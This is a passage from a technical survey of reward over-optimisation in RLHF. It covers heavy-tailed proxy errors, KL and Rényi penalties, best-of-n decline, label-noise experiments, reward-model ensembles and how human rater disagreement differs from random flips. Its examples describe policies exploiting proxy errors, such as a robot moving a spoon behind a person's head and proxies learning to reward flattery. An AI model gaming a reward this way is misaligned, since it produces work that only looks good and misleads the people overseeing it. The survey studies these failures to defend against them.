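| Laplace | 2.7 times | Stays at 2.7 | Levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.4 times | Falls towards 1 | Eventually returns to the starting average |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the results in the last column in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that errors are independent and that true quality has an upper and a lower limit. In simulations up to n = 512, quality rose and then fell for t distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it kept rising, although in theory it must eventually fall there too.

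Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not always prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the proxy reward. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

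The proof uses a policy that very occasionally produces a very high-scoring response. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that the original policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by more than one point, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.013 nats. Producing scores above a million once in a million responses gives the same gain with about 0.00003 nats. If scores are normally distributed, the divergence instead rises as the scores get higher, from about 5 nats to gain one point using scores above 10 to about 50 nats using scores above 100.

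Almost all of this policy's responses are the same as before, so if true quality is light-tailed, average true quality stays close to its starting level however high the proxy reward goes. This part of the theory holds even if the errors depend on quality, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does when training chat assistants.

More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero if the errors and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

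The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalty would let both reward and KL divergence grow, perhaps along with quality. They worry more about training methods that hold the divergence near a fixed target. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. In their result, quality returns to its starting level, whereas over-optimisation can push it below that level.

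Their own tests found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible string, so a few extreme scores may still exist.

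Later work has mostly looked for a better penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more severely. They prove that this limits how far the proxy reward can rise for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, and that best-of-n has a similar limit. However, limiting the proxy reward doesn't guarantee good responses.

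One set of experiments made a proxy's rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to a high power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model used only for grading rose and then collapsed. Stricter Rényi penalties made proxy reward and graded quality rise more consistently. The transformation preserved the proxy's ranking of responses, so best-of-n would have chosen the same responses before and after it. An error in the scale of the rewards can therefore ruin reinforcement learning without affecting best-of-n.

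Zhang and colleagues deliberately created the heavy tails and agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect reward models but assumes light-tailed noise, so it also leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

Randomly flipped labels are unlikely to cause heavy tails in a proxy's scores. Each label records only a win or a loss, and flipping some labels pulls the scores closer together. If a proxy gives a few responses enormous scores, the cause is more likely to be how it generalizes to unfamiliar text.

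### Errors that worsen in the direction of the search

Light-tailed errors can still make quality fall if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

A policy can exploit errors even when they average zero. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the rest are scored without error. Expected quality works out to about 0.89 for responses that score 1.5 but only 0.29 for those that score 4. Most responses that score 4 are mediocre ones with large errors, because responses with a quality of 4 are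 rarer. Expected quality falls over a wide range of scores, but at extreme scores it should approach 1, rather than 0 as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach those scores.

Unbiased noise alone can make quality fall, provided it is larger for some responses than for others. Gui and colleagues prove that if normally distributed errors are largest for the worst responses, best-of-n can do worse than random selection. In one of their simulations, quality declined even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

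Overall accuracy can be misleading because best-of-n mostly selects responses near the top of the ranking. At n = 64, nearly half the winners come from the top 1% of responses. Quality can decline only if, somewhere in the ranking, responses with higher scores are worse on average than those below them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. It splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive before training.

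Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth of the ranking was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on programming problems. One model did best when choosing from n = 2 responses and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others, including a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, did worse than random selection as soon as n exceeded 1. Light-tailed scores evidently offer limited protection. Gui and colleagues also found that ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted these failures about as well as their measure of the top of the ranking did.

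For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline begins. Suppose that the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ₀ but a larger standard deviation σ₀. With few samples, the higher mean usually lets a right answer win. With many, the wider spread gives the highest score to a wrong one. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

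n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2(σ₀ − σ₁)²]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this happens when n is about 3,000. Halving the difference between the means lowers that to about 7, although the approximation is crude for such a small n.

Under the formula, random flips can make a decline start earlier by shrinking the real difference between good and bad responses without shrinking the chance errors in the same way. If both shrank by the same factor, the factor would cancel and nothing would change. If the chance errors are larger for bad responses, a proxy trained on noisy labels can peak at a much smaller n than one trained on clean labels. How much smaller depends on how the errors vary with response quality, which the flip rate alone doesn't determine.

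## What experiments find when label noise is added or removed

Random label flips could merely make a search less effective or make quality peak much sooner, depending on the proxy's other flaws. Experiments that change only the noise can show which happens in practice.

Coste and colleagues reversed some of a gold reward model's labels and optimised against the resulting proxies with best-of-n and PPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a similar experiment with a much larger gold evaluator, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a smaller test. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated robots, for which a program defines the true reward.

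| Experiment | Gold evaluator | Noise | Proxy | Optimiser | Effect of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | 25% random flips; 35% in one check | 7M to 1.3B (44M at 35%) | Best-of-n up to 12,500; PPO | Makes over-optimisation easier to observe under best-of-n |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 70B reward model | Labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, changing 33.6% | 0.6B and 1.7B | Best-of-n up to 8,192; reweighted samples | Peak quality follows the same trend, with more scatter |
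| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | 8B reward model | 15% random flips | 1.1B | PPO and variants | Lowers gold scores for every method |
| Tien and colleagues | Program | Four kinds, including 10% random flips | Small network | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy stays high but policies get much worse |

### Random flips and small proxies

Coste and colleagues made two copies of their training comparisons, one with the gold model's labels and one with 25% of those labels reversed. The gold model graded the policies from both copies without added noise.

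On the clean copy, they found over-optimisation difficult to observe under best-of-n, even with n as high as 12,500, which took about 700 GPU-hours. Of five clean-label proxies with 44 million parameters, some over-optimised and at least one did not. They therefore used the noisy copy, which made the decline visible, to reproduce Gao and colleagues' results on proxy size and data under best-of-n.

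This agrees with AlpacaFarm, where random flips also made the decline start earlier. The gold evaluator here was a reward model instead of a pool of prompted language models, and the proxies were less than a fifth of the size, so the effect doesn't depend on AlpacaFarm's particular judges. The result also qualifies the evidence that consistent labels are enough to prevent the decline, because quality can fall without any noise, and an experiment with a smaller computing budget might have missed it.

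Coste and colleagues then tested whether several proxies together were harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same comparisons and combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose the five proxies give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because one proxy overrates it. The second scores higher under the other two methods, by 1.5 to 1 when the lowest score is used and by 1.5 to 0 when the variance is subtracted with a weight of 0.5.

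With clean labels, none of the three ensembles over-optimised under best-of-n sampling. When 25% of the labels were flipped, the mean ensemble over-optimised, but the two cautious methods did not. The ensembles still outperformed single proxies when 35% of the labels were flipped.

Ensembles helped with the noisy labels, which is a little surprising because all five proxies were trained on the same flips. If the flips happened to favour a bad habit, they favoured it in every proxy's training data. But the proxies disagreed with each other much more when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones, even at the start of PPO, so the random seed evidently affected what each proxy learned from the flips. A cautious ensemble can avoid mistakes that only some of its members make, but not mistakes that all five share.

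At n = 12,500, the ensembles' average gold score was up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. If the noise did not improve the ensembles, a single proxy's final score with noisy labels was at most 1.3/1.75, or 74%, of its score with clean labels. The flipped labels therefore seem to have lowered a single proxy's final score by at least a quarter. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures, and it combines any loss before the peak with any fall after it.

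Win-rates changed much less. The ensemble with the variance penalty beat single proxies 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. Part of the contrast may arise because the same absolute improvement is a larger percentage of a smaller score. Win-rates are also less sensitive to severe failures.

The ensembles' advantage under noise was larger for bigger proxies. With 1.3 billion parameters, the same kind of ensemble won 73.8% of the time. This may be because a larger proxy, trained for five passes over the data, fits more of the individual flipped labels, and each seed fits them differently. Coste and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

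Under PPO, the noise affected how strong the KL penalty needed to be. With 25% of labels flipped, a single proxy stopped over-optimising only at a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality a lot. The two cautious ensembles needed only 0.01 and lost almost no quality. For the mean ensemble, the best penalty was 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with noisy ones, so a penalty tuned on clean labels would have been ten times too small for noisy ones.

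### More data and a larger evaluator

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For the noisy runs, it drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry probability that the two gold scores imply, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

Flipping 33.6% of labels uniformly would have been harsher, because the Bradley-Terry formula mostly changes labels on pairs of similar quality. Under the formula, the response with the lower gold score wins 48% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

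The paper also derives a limit on how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the rise in the average gold score over the starting policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, and M is the number of comparisons. The symbol p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how much comparisons on one prompt help with another.

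The formula combines two limits. A policy that moves only K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however much information it has. The data sets the other limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even with the exact gold score of each relevant response, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of N normally distributed scores is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

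This limit is the same for clean and noisy labels because its proof already assumes the policy has exact knowledge of every compared response. Noise does affect how close a policy can get to the limit. One achievable strategy is to compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and rank the responses by their share of wins. Clean labels recover the true order exactly. Noisy labels make the shares less accurate, but the errors average out as M grows because each response takes part in more comparisons. In both cases, the guaranteed gain is a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}), but with noisy labels the constant depends on the ratio of the noise to the spread of gold scores. This difference disappears when K and p√(2M) are both very large.

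A rough calculation, which isn't part of the theorem, shows why the form still holds. At a 25% flip rate, 10,000 labels on close pairs carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. If p is 0.01, reducing M from 10,000 to 2,500 lowers the limit by only 14%, from 3.26σ to 2.80σ, because M is inside a logarithm and a square root. But the KL divergence at which the two limits meet falls from 5.3 nats to 3.9, equivalent to going from best-of-545 to best-of-138. By this estimate, noise has a modest effect on how good the best policy is but a large effect on when to stop optimising.

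The theory assumes an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold score given all the comparisons, so a response with little evidence in its favour gets a score near the average. Optimising that proxy harder can't reduce expected quality, however noisy the labels are. If noise makes quality fall in a real experiment, the proxy must be giving high scores to responses with little evidence in their favour.

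In the experiments, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy achieved and checked whether these peaks rose in line with √(log M). They used best-of-n and a second method, tilting, which reweights sampled responses to approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The R² values, which would be 1 for a perfect fit, were:

| Proxy | Best-of-n, clean | Best-of-n, noisy | Tilting, clean | Tilting, noisy |
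|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.953 |

For the smaller proxy under best-of-n, the share of variation the curve doesn't explain rises from 0.8% to 4.9%. With noisy labels, a logarithm fits that proxy's peaks slightly better than a square root does, with an R² of 0.954, so the data don't establish that the peaks follow a square root. They do rule out much faster growth, since a straight line in M has an R² of 0.537. The researchers suggest that more data is needed to see the trend clearly when labels are noisy.

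Noise could be harmful even when the curve fits well. The researchers fitted the curve's height and slope separately for each condition, so noise could lower every peak without changing R². The peaks also don't show how steeply quality falls afterwards.

The test was also easy because both methods choose among 8,192 responses from the starting policy, and the training comparisons came from that same policy. The proxies therefore never had to score the unfamiliar text that reinforcement learning can produce, where Gao and colleagues expect the worst errors. Noise could do more damage on such text.

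### A proxy that looks better and works worse

Tien and colleagues studied what happens when optimisation leads to unfamiliar situations. In their main tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch. A simulated user compares recordings of the robot's behaviour, a small network learns a proxy from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the robot on the proxy's scores.

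The policies failed even with perfect labels and 52,326 comparisons:

| Task | Proxy's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate when trained on the proxy | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The proxy rewarded a low signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a small distance. The two measures match until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past it, so the trained robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

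The researchers then tested four simulated users, each imperfect in a different way. One chose probabilistically according to the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to earlier parts of a recording, one skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, and one reversed 10% of its choices at random. Policy performance fell sharply, while the proxies' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. For the probabilistic user and the one that skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

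The probabilistic user made few mistakes. In the two datasets where Tien and colleagues counted them, it mislabelled 2.7% and 2.9% of pairs. To see what these mistakes did, the researchers measured the distance between each proxy and the true reward in the feeding task. Their measure, called EPIC, depends on which situations one uses for the comparison:

| Labels | Distance from the true reward on the training recordings | Distance on the behaviour that optimisation produced |
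|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Probabilistic user | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The proxy with noisy labels was closer to the truth on the training recordings but further from it on the behaviour the robot learned, so an experimenter who checked the proxies before optimising would have picked the wrong one.

These distances are averages over three seeds, and the differences are small. The study also measured how far the policy moved from the training data, with mixed results. Noisy labels led it further away in the feeding task, but in the reaching task they did so with the medium dataset and not the large one.

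Tien and colleagues also report that adding comparisons seemed to make noisy labels more harmful, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. This conflicts with the theory that random errors average out, and with the results from language models. One possible reason is that the researchers compared every recording in a dataset with every other, so the large dataset's 52,326 comparisons involve only 324 recordings, while the medium dataset's 7,140 comparisons involve 120. The large dataset therefore has seven times as many labels but less than three times as much behaviour. This could explain why more labels didn't help much, but not why they would hurt.

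The robots' proxies took a short list of measurements, such as joint angles and distances, as input, so the size of the effect may differ for chat assistants. But the experiment shows that even a few wrong labels can change how a proxy scores unfamiliar behaviour without reducing its accuracy on familiar behaviour.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs misses the damage

Some studies of label noise flip some of the training labels and measure how often the reward model picks the better response in new pairs, without optimising a policy. Moderate flipping often looks harmless by this measure. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, for example, found that flips affected reward models' confidence before their performance. This is compatible with Coste and colleagues' finding that flips bring out over-optimisation, because accuracy on ordinary pairs and robustness to optimisation depend on different responses.

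In the earlier example, a bad habit appears in one response in 200, so it distinguishes the two responses in only about 1% of random pairs. If training on flipped labels makes the proxy reward the habit strongly, its accuracy on random pairs can fall by at most about one percentage point. The share of prompts with at least one sampled response showing the habit rises from 8% in best-of-16 to more than 99% in best-of-1024. Such a response will usually win if the proxy's bonus for the habit is large enough, so an error that barely affects benchmark accuracy can determine the selected response for nearly every prompt in best-of-1024.

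*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* shows that the proxy reward model was less accurate on unfamiliar text. The researchers added a second output to the proxy and trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses used for reward training. They then sorted the policy's responses by whether they contained any token to which this output assigned almost no probability, and paired each response with one from the starting policy. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs without such tokens but only 58.1% of pairs with them. Two repeat runs gave 71.6% against 62.3% and 74.8% against 59.0%. As training went on, a growing share of the policy's responses contained these tokens. A test set drawn from the original comparisons would contain few such responses.

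Small differences in validation loss, which measures how well the proxy predicts held-out labels, are no more informative than small differences in accuracy. Among Coste and colleagues' five proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while some with lower losses did. With only five proxies, this could be chance. Accuracy helped to predict best-of-n failures in Gui and colleagues' tests, but it is a weak test of whether a given amount of label noise matters.

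Flipped labels in the test set pull measured accuracy towards 50%, just as flips during grading do to win-rates, so real differences between proxies become harder to detect. An experimenter who adds noise to the training labels should therefore keep the test labels clean.

### Whether noise changes the winner

Many researchers use simulations to choose between methods. For that purpose, noise matters if it changes the order in which the methods finish.

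In Coste and colleagues' experiments, label noise mostly did not change how the methods compared. The cautious ensembles matched or beat single proxies under PPO at every penalty tested, and they beat them under best-of-n with and without flipped labels. The exception was the mean ensemble under best-of-n, which avoided over-optimisation as the cautious ensembles did when labels were clean but was less safe when they were noisy. A researcher who tested only clean labels might have chosen it for its simplicity.

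*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* also found that flipping 15% of the labels did not change which method performed best. The paper compared its own method, BSPO, with ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward and two cautious ensembles. BSPO assigns a very low value to any token to which the proxy reward model's second output gives almost no probability, which steers the policy away from text unlike the proxy's training data. The flipped labels lowered the gold score for all the methods, but BSPO still reduced over-optimisation and came first.

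BSPO's robustness plausibly comes from its second output, which learns what text appears in the comparisons, because flipping a label doesn't change the text. The flips can still damage the proxy's scores for familiar responses, which would explain why BSPO did worse than it did with clean labels. The noise was also fairly mild. At a 15% flip rate, a label on a close pair keeps about half its information, compared with a quarter at 25%.

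The same team also compared methods without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare the policies optimized against it. Ordinary PPO's Elo rating rose from 1,178 to 1,182 halfway through training and then fell to 1,164, even though the proxy was 82.9% accurate on test pairs. A cautious ensemble finished at 1,195 and BSPO at 1,254. The methods ranked in the same order as in the simulations, but PPO's rise and fall were small, and the judge was again a language model rather than people.

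Both teams tested safeguards they recommend, and both mostly used uniform flips. The agreement between their clean and noisy rankings is encouraging but covers only a few methods. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-1024 ranked far above PPO with one consistent judge's labels but below it with noisy or human labels, which is a reason for caution. Noise seems more likely to change a ranking when one of the methods searches very hard without a safeguard, because that method depends most on the proxy being accurate on rare responses.

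Another way to deal with noise is to change how the proxy learns. Suppose the proxy scores the recorded winner d points above the loser. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for that comparison, which training tries to reduce, is log(1 + e^(−d)). If the flip rate ε is known, one noise-robust loss allows for the chance that the label is wrong:

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−d))]

With ε = 0.25, this loss cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39, however strongly the label contradicts the proxy. The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so a single flipped label can have a much larger effect on training. Experimenters have to estimate the flip rate ε, for instance from held-out comparisons, as in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*.

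A second noise-robust loss corrects the average instead:

log(1 + e^(−d)) − εd / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the ordinary loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. But at ε = 0.25 the extra term is d/2, so the loss for a single comparison falls without limit as d grows. A proxy with enough parameters to fit individual labels, including the flipped ones, can keep reducing this loss by making its scores more extreme. Training therefore needs another constraint, such as early stopping.

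Neither loss can recover the information lost to label flips. With plenty of data and uniform flips, an ordinary proxy already ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n gains little from a correction. With scarce data, the first loss may help by limiting the effect of individual flips.

The corrections should have a larger effect under a KL penalty, because they restore the score gaps that the flips shrank. But they also magnify chance errors, as lowering β does, so a corrected proxy might over-optimise sooner than an uncorrected one. A fair test would compare the two at equal KL divergence and keep optimising well past the point where quality peaks.

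## Whether random label flips resemble human disagreement

Most of these experiments add noise by flipping a fixed share of labels, regardless of the pair or the rater. But people disagree more about some pairs than others, and some people consistently want something different from the majority. A simulator can therefore match how often people disagree without reproducing the patterns that a policy could exploit.

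### Three pools with the same rate of disagreement

Suppose that every comparison offers a frank response and a more flattering one. In each of three pools of raters, 25% of judgements favour flattery, but for different reasons:

- In the random-flip pool, every rater prefers frankness but records the wrong choice 25% of the time.
- In the close-call pool, every rater prefers frankness. On half of the pairs the responses are so alike that raters guess, and on the other half they always choose correctly.
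- In the split pool, three-quarters of the raters always choose the frank response and the rest always choose the flattering one.

| | Random flips | Close calls | Split pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favour flattery | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two different raters agree | 62.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| One rater makes the same choice twice | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Comparisons a policy can win with one style for everyone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
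| Comparisons it can win if it recognises the rater | 75% | 75% | 100% |

If each pair gets one label from a randomly chosen, anonymous rater, the random-flip pool and the split pool produce statistically identical data, so a proxy trained on either would learn the same thing. But a policy that can recognise the raters in the split pool can flatter a quarter of them and win every comparison. In the random-flip pool, recognising the rater doesn't help the policy, because nothing about the rater predicts which labels are wrong.

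The close-call pool contains as many errors as the random-flip pool, but its labels are more informative. If the quality gaps between paired responses follow a normal distribution and raters guess on the closest half, a habit that makes responses slightly worse lowers their win rate by about 80% as much as it would with perfect labels, compared with 50% under random flips. When only win rates are used, 10,000 labels from the close-call pool are as informative as about 6,300 perfect labels, while 10,000 from the random-flip pool are as informative as 2,500.

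*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from comparisons, proves that independent label flips at rate ε multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε without reducing the variance that each label adds. If errors instead occur mainly near ties, comparisons with a large gap keep almost their full weight.

A minority can also change the reward for everyone. Suppose that three-quarters of raters care only about accuracy and toss a coin when two responses are equally accurate, while the other quarter always choose the more flattering one. Among equally accurate responses, the flattering one wins

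0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. A proxy will learn to reward flattery, and more data will only make it more certain. For the majority, this works like a verifier's systematic error, although no rater has made a mistake.

### How often people disagree

If two raters make independent errors at the same rate ε, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs. Yagubyan cites human agreement of 81% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and 66% on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. Random flip rates of about 11% and 22% would produce these levels of agreement. AlpacaFarm used a higher flip rate, 25%, in addition to the disagreement already present in its simulated crowd.

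The conversion assumes that every disagreement is a reversal, which is false when raters can declare a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house experts with a second group of annotators on 209 pairs. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining pairs, roughly a quarter of the total, one group saw a tie and the other had a preference. Reproducing the 30% disagreement by flipping labels would therefore greatly exaggerate how often people contradict each other.

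The same conversion works for one person's repeated judgements. The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. The implied rate is 29% for choices that participants first called slight and 15% for strong ones. We would expect more flips when the choice is close, but with only 75 repeated comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the strong preferences, because the slight ones were so inconsistent.

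### Estimates of noise in preference datasets

Most datasets contain too few repeated judgements to measure inconsistency directly, so researchers estimate it from the labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. They report the flagged share as the estimated noise:

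| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures are not flip rates. If someone had reversed 47.8% of SHP's labels at random, each label on a close pair would carry about 0.2% of the information in a clean one, and the dataset would be almost useless. The method also scores single responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons. A good response that lost to a better one may therefore look mislabelled, which could explain part of the gap between these two datasets and the rest. Estimates for the same dataset also vary widely. Im and Li cite an estimate from other work of over 25% noise in HH-RLHF.

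Cleanlab can also miss systematic errors, because it estimates noise from how predictable the labels are. If annotators always prefer the longer response, a model can predict their labels perfectly, and Cleanlab has nothing to flag even when the longer response is worse.

Published data can also understate disagreement because contested examples have been left out. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the original release of HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, excluded examples on which annotators strongly disagreed. A simulator calibrated to that release would therefore show less disagreement than the annotators did.

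### Disagreement depends on the item and the person

*Diverging Preferences* examined 100 contested examples from each of two datasets. Annotators often disagreed about how to organise a response, matters of personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. A uniform flip rate can't represent this pattern, because it makes disagreement as likely over a plain factual mistake as over a poem.

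*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also found that repeated ratings of the same responses often formed clusters or split towards opposite ends of the scale, rather than scattering slightly around an average. If half of the raters give a response one point out of five and half give it five, the average is three, a score that no rater gave.

Other evidence shows stable differences between people. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their answers. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.41 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A classifier identified the annotator from one label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 annotations by the same person.

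The classifier could use the wording of the explanations, so it partly recognised writing style. The annotators were also judging what sentences meant, not which response they preferred. But they used the labels differently too. For example, one chose "neutral" more than the others, and another chose "contradiction" most often.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability score for each of 227 annotators in MultiPref, a preference dataset that records who made each judgement. Most scored highly, but a sizeable minority did not. Giving the minority's labels less weight raised a trained Llama-3-8B model's win rate on an automatic benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%. This suggests the estimates captured something useful, but it doesn't show that the minority were careless. A method that learns reliability from agreement with others can give a low score to an annotator who consistently chooses unusually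 short answers. The win rate may also have risen partly because the benchmark's judge favours the same kinds of answers as the majority.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

Agreement rates and estimated noise rates count both an accidental click and a sincere minority opinion as deviations from the majority. Asking the same person again helps, because a stable preference should survive repetition. It doesn't settle the matter, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes four things that a recorded choice might be:

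- an answer from someone who has no opinion,
- an opinion formed on the spot, which a different wording or context could change,
- an artefact of how the researchers asked the question, and
- a genuine preference.

Repeating a question would often reveal that an annotator has no opinion, but not that two annotators understand "helpful" differently. If one takes it to mean "informative" and the other "emotionally supportive", both could answer consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference of taste even though better instructions might have removed it.

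The paper also finds that inconsistent annotators can skew ratings in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Symmetric random errors would have mostly averaged out. Some of the shift might still come from careless answers, which tend to pull an average towards the middle of the scale, or from real differences of opinion between the annotators who were removed and those who stayed.

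The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from raters who never make random mistakes. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response's true score and always chooses the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, a randomly chosen rater's answers obey the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The same formula describes a single rater whose judgement varies from one occasion to the next. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show whether the randomness in a dataset comes from differences between raters or from inconsistency within each rater.

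### Simulators with more realistic errors

Sun and colleagues also propose a simple model for errors on close calls. If the true scores of two responses differ by Δr, an annotator chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔr))

where β measures the annotator's ability. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the annotator approaches perfection. With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry noise of the 2026 scaling experiments.

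Accuracy depends on the responses as well as the annotator. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the gap between the two responses' scores, multiplied by β, has a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% when the standard deviation is 2. (The paper attributes these figures to the spread of individual responses' scores, but recalculating them shows that they fit the spread of the gaps.) If a policy began to produce responses of more similar quality, the same annotators would therefore label fewer pairs correctly, an effect that a fixed flip rate leaves out.

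If the spread is set so that 25% of labels are wrong, as in the three pools, each label is worth about half a clean one by the earlier calculation. That is less than in the close-call pool but twice as much as under uniform flips.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for simulated robots that includes a wider range of errors. Its scripted teachers compare short recordings of a robot's behaviour, using a known true reward. One teacher is perfect. Four others each have one of the faults of Tien and colleagues' simulated users: choosing probabilistically, reversing 10% of choices, skipping poor pairs, or giving less weight to earlier steps. A fifth declares a tie when the two rewards are close.

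The researchers trained policies with two algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, and measured the policies' true reward. Wrong labels from the probabilistic teacher and the teacher that reversed choices often led to poor performance. But on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, skipping pairs or declaring ties worked better than always giving a perfect choice. Human-like behaviour in a teacher therefore does not always hurt performance, and forcing a choice on every pair may remove something useful.

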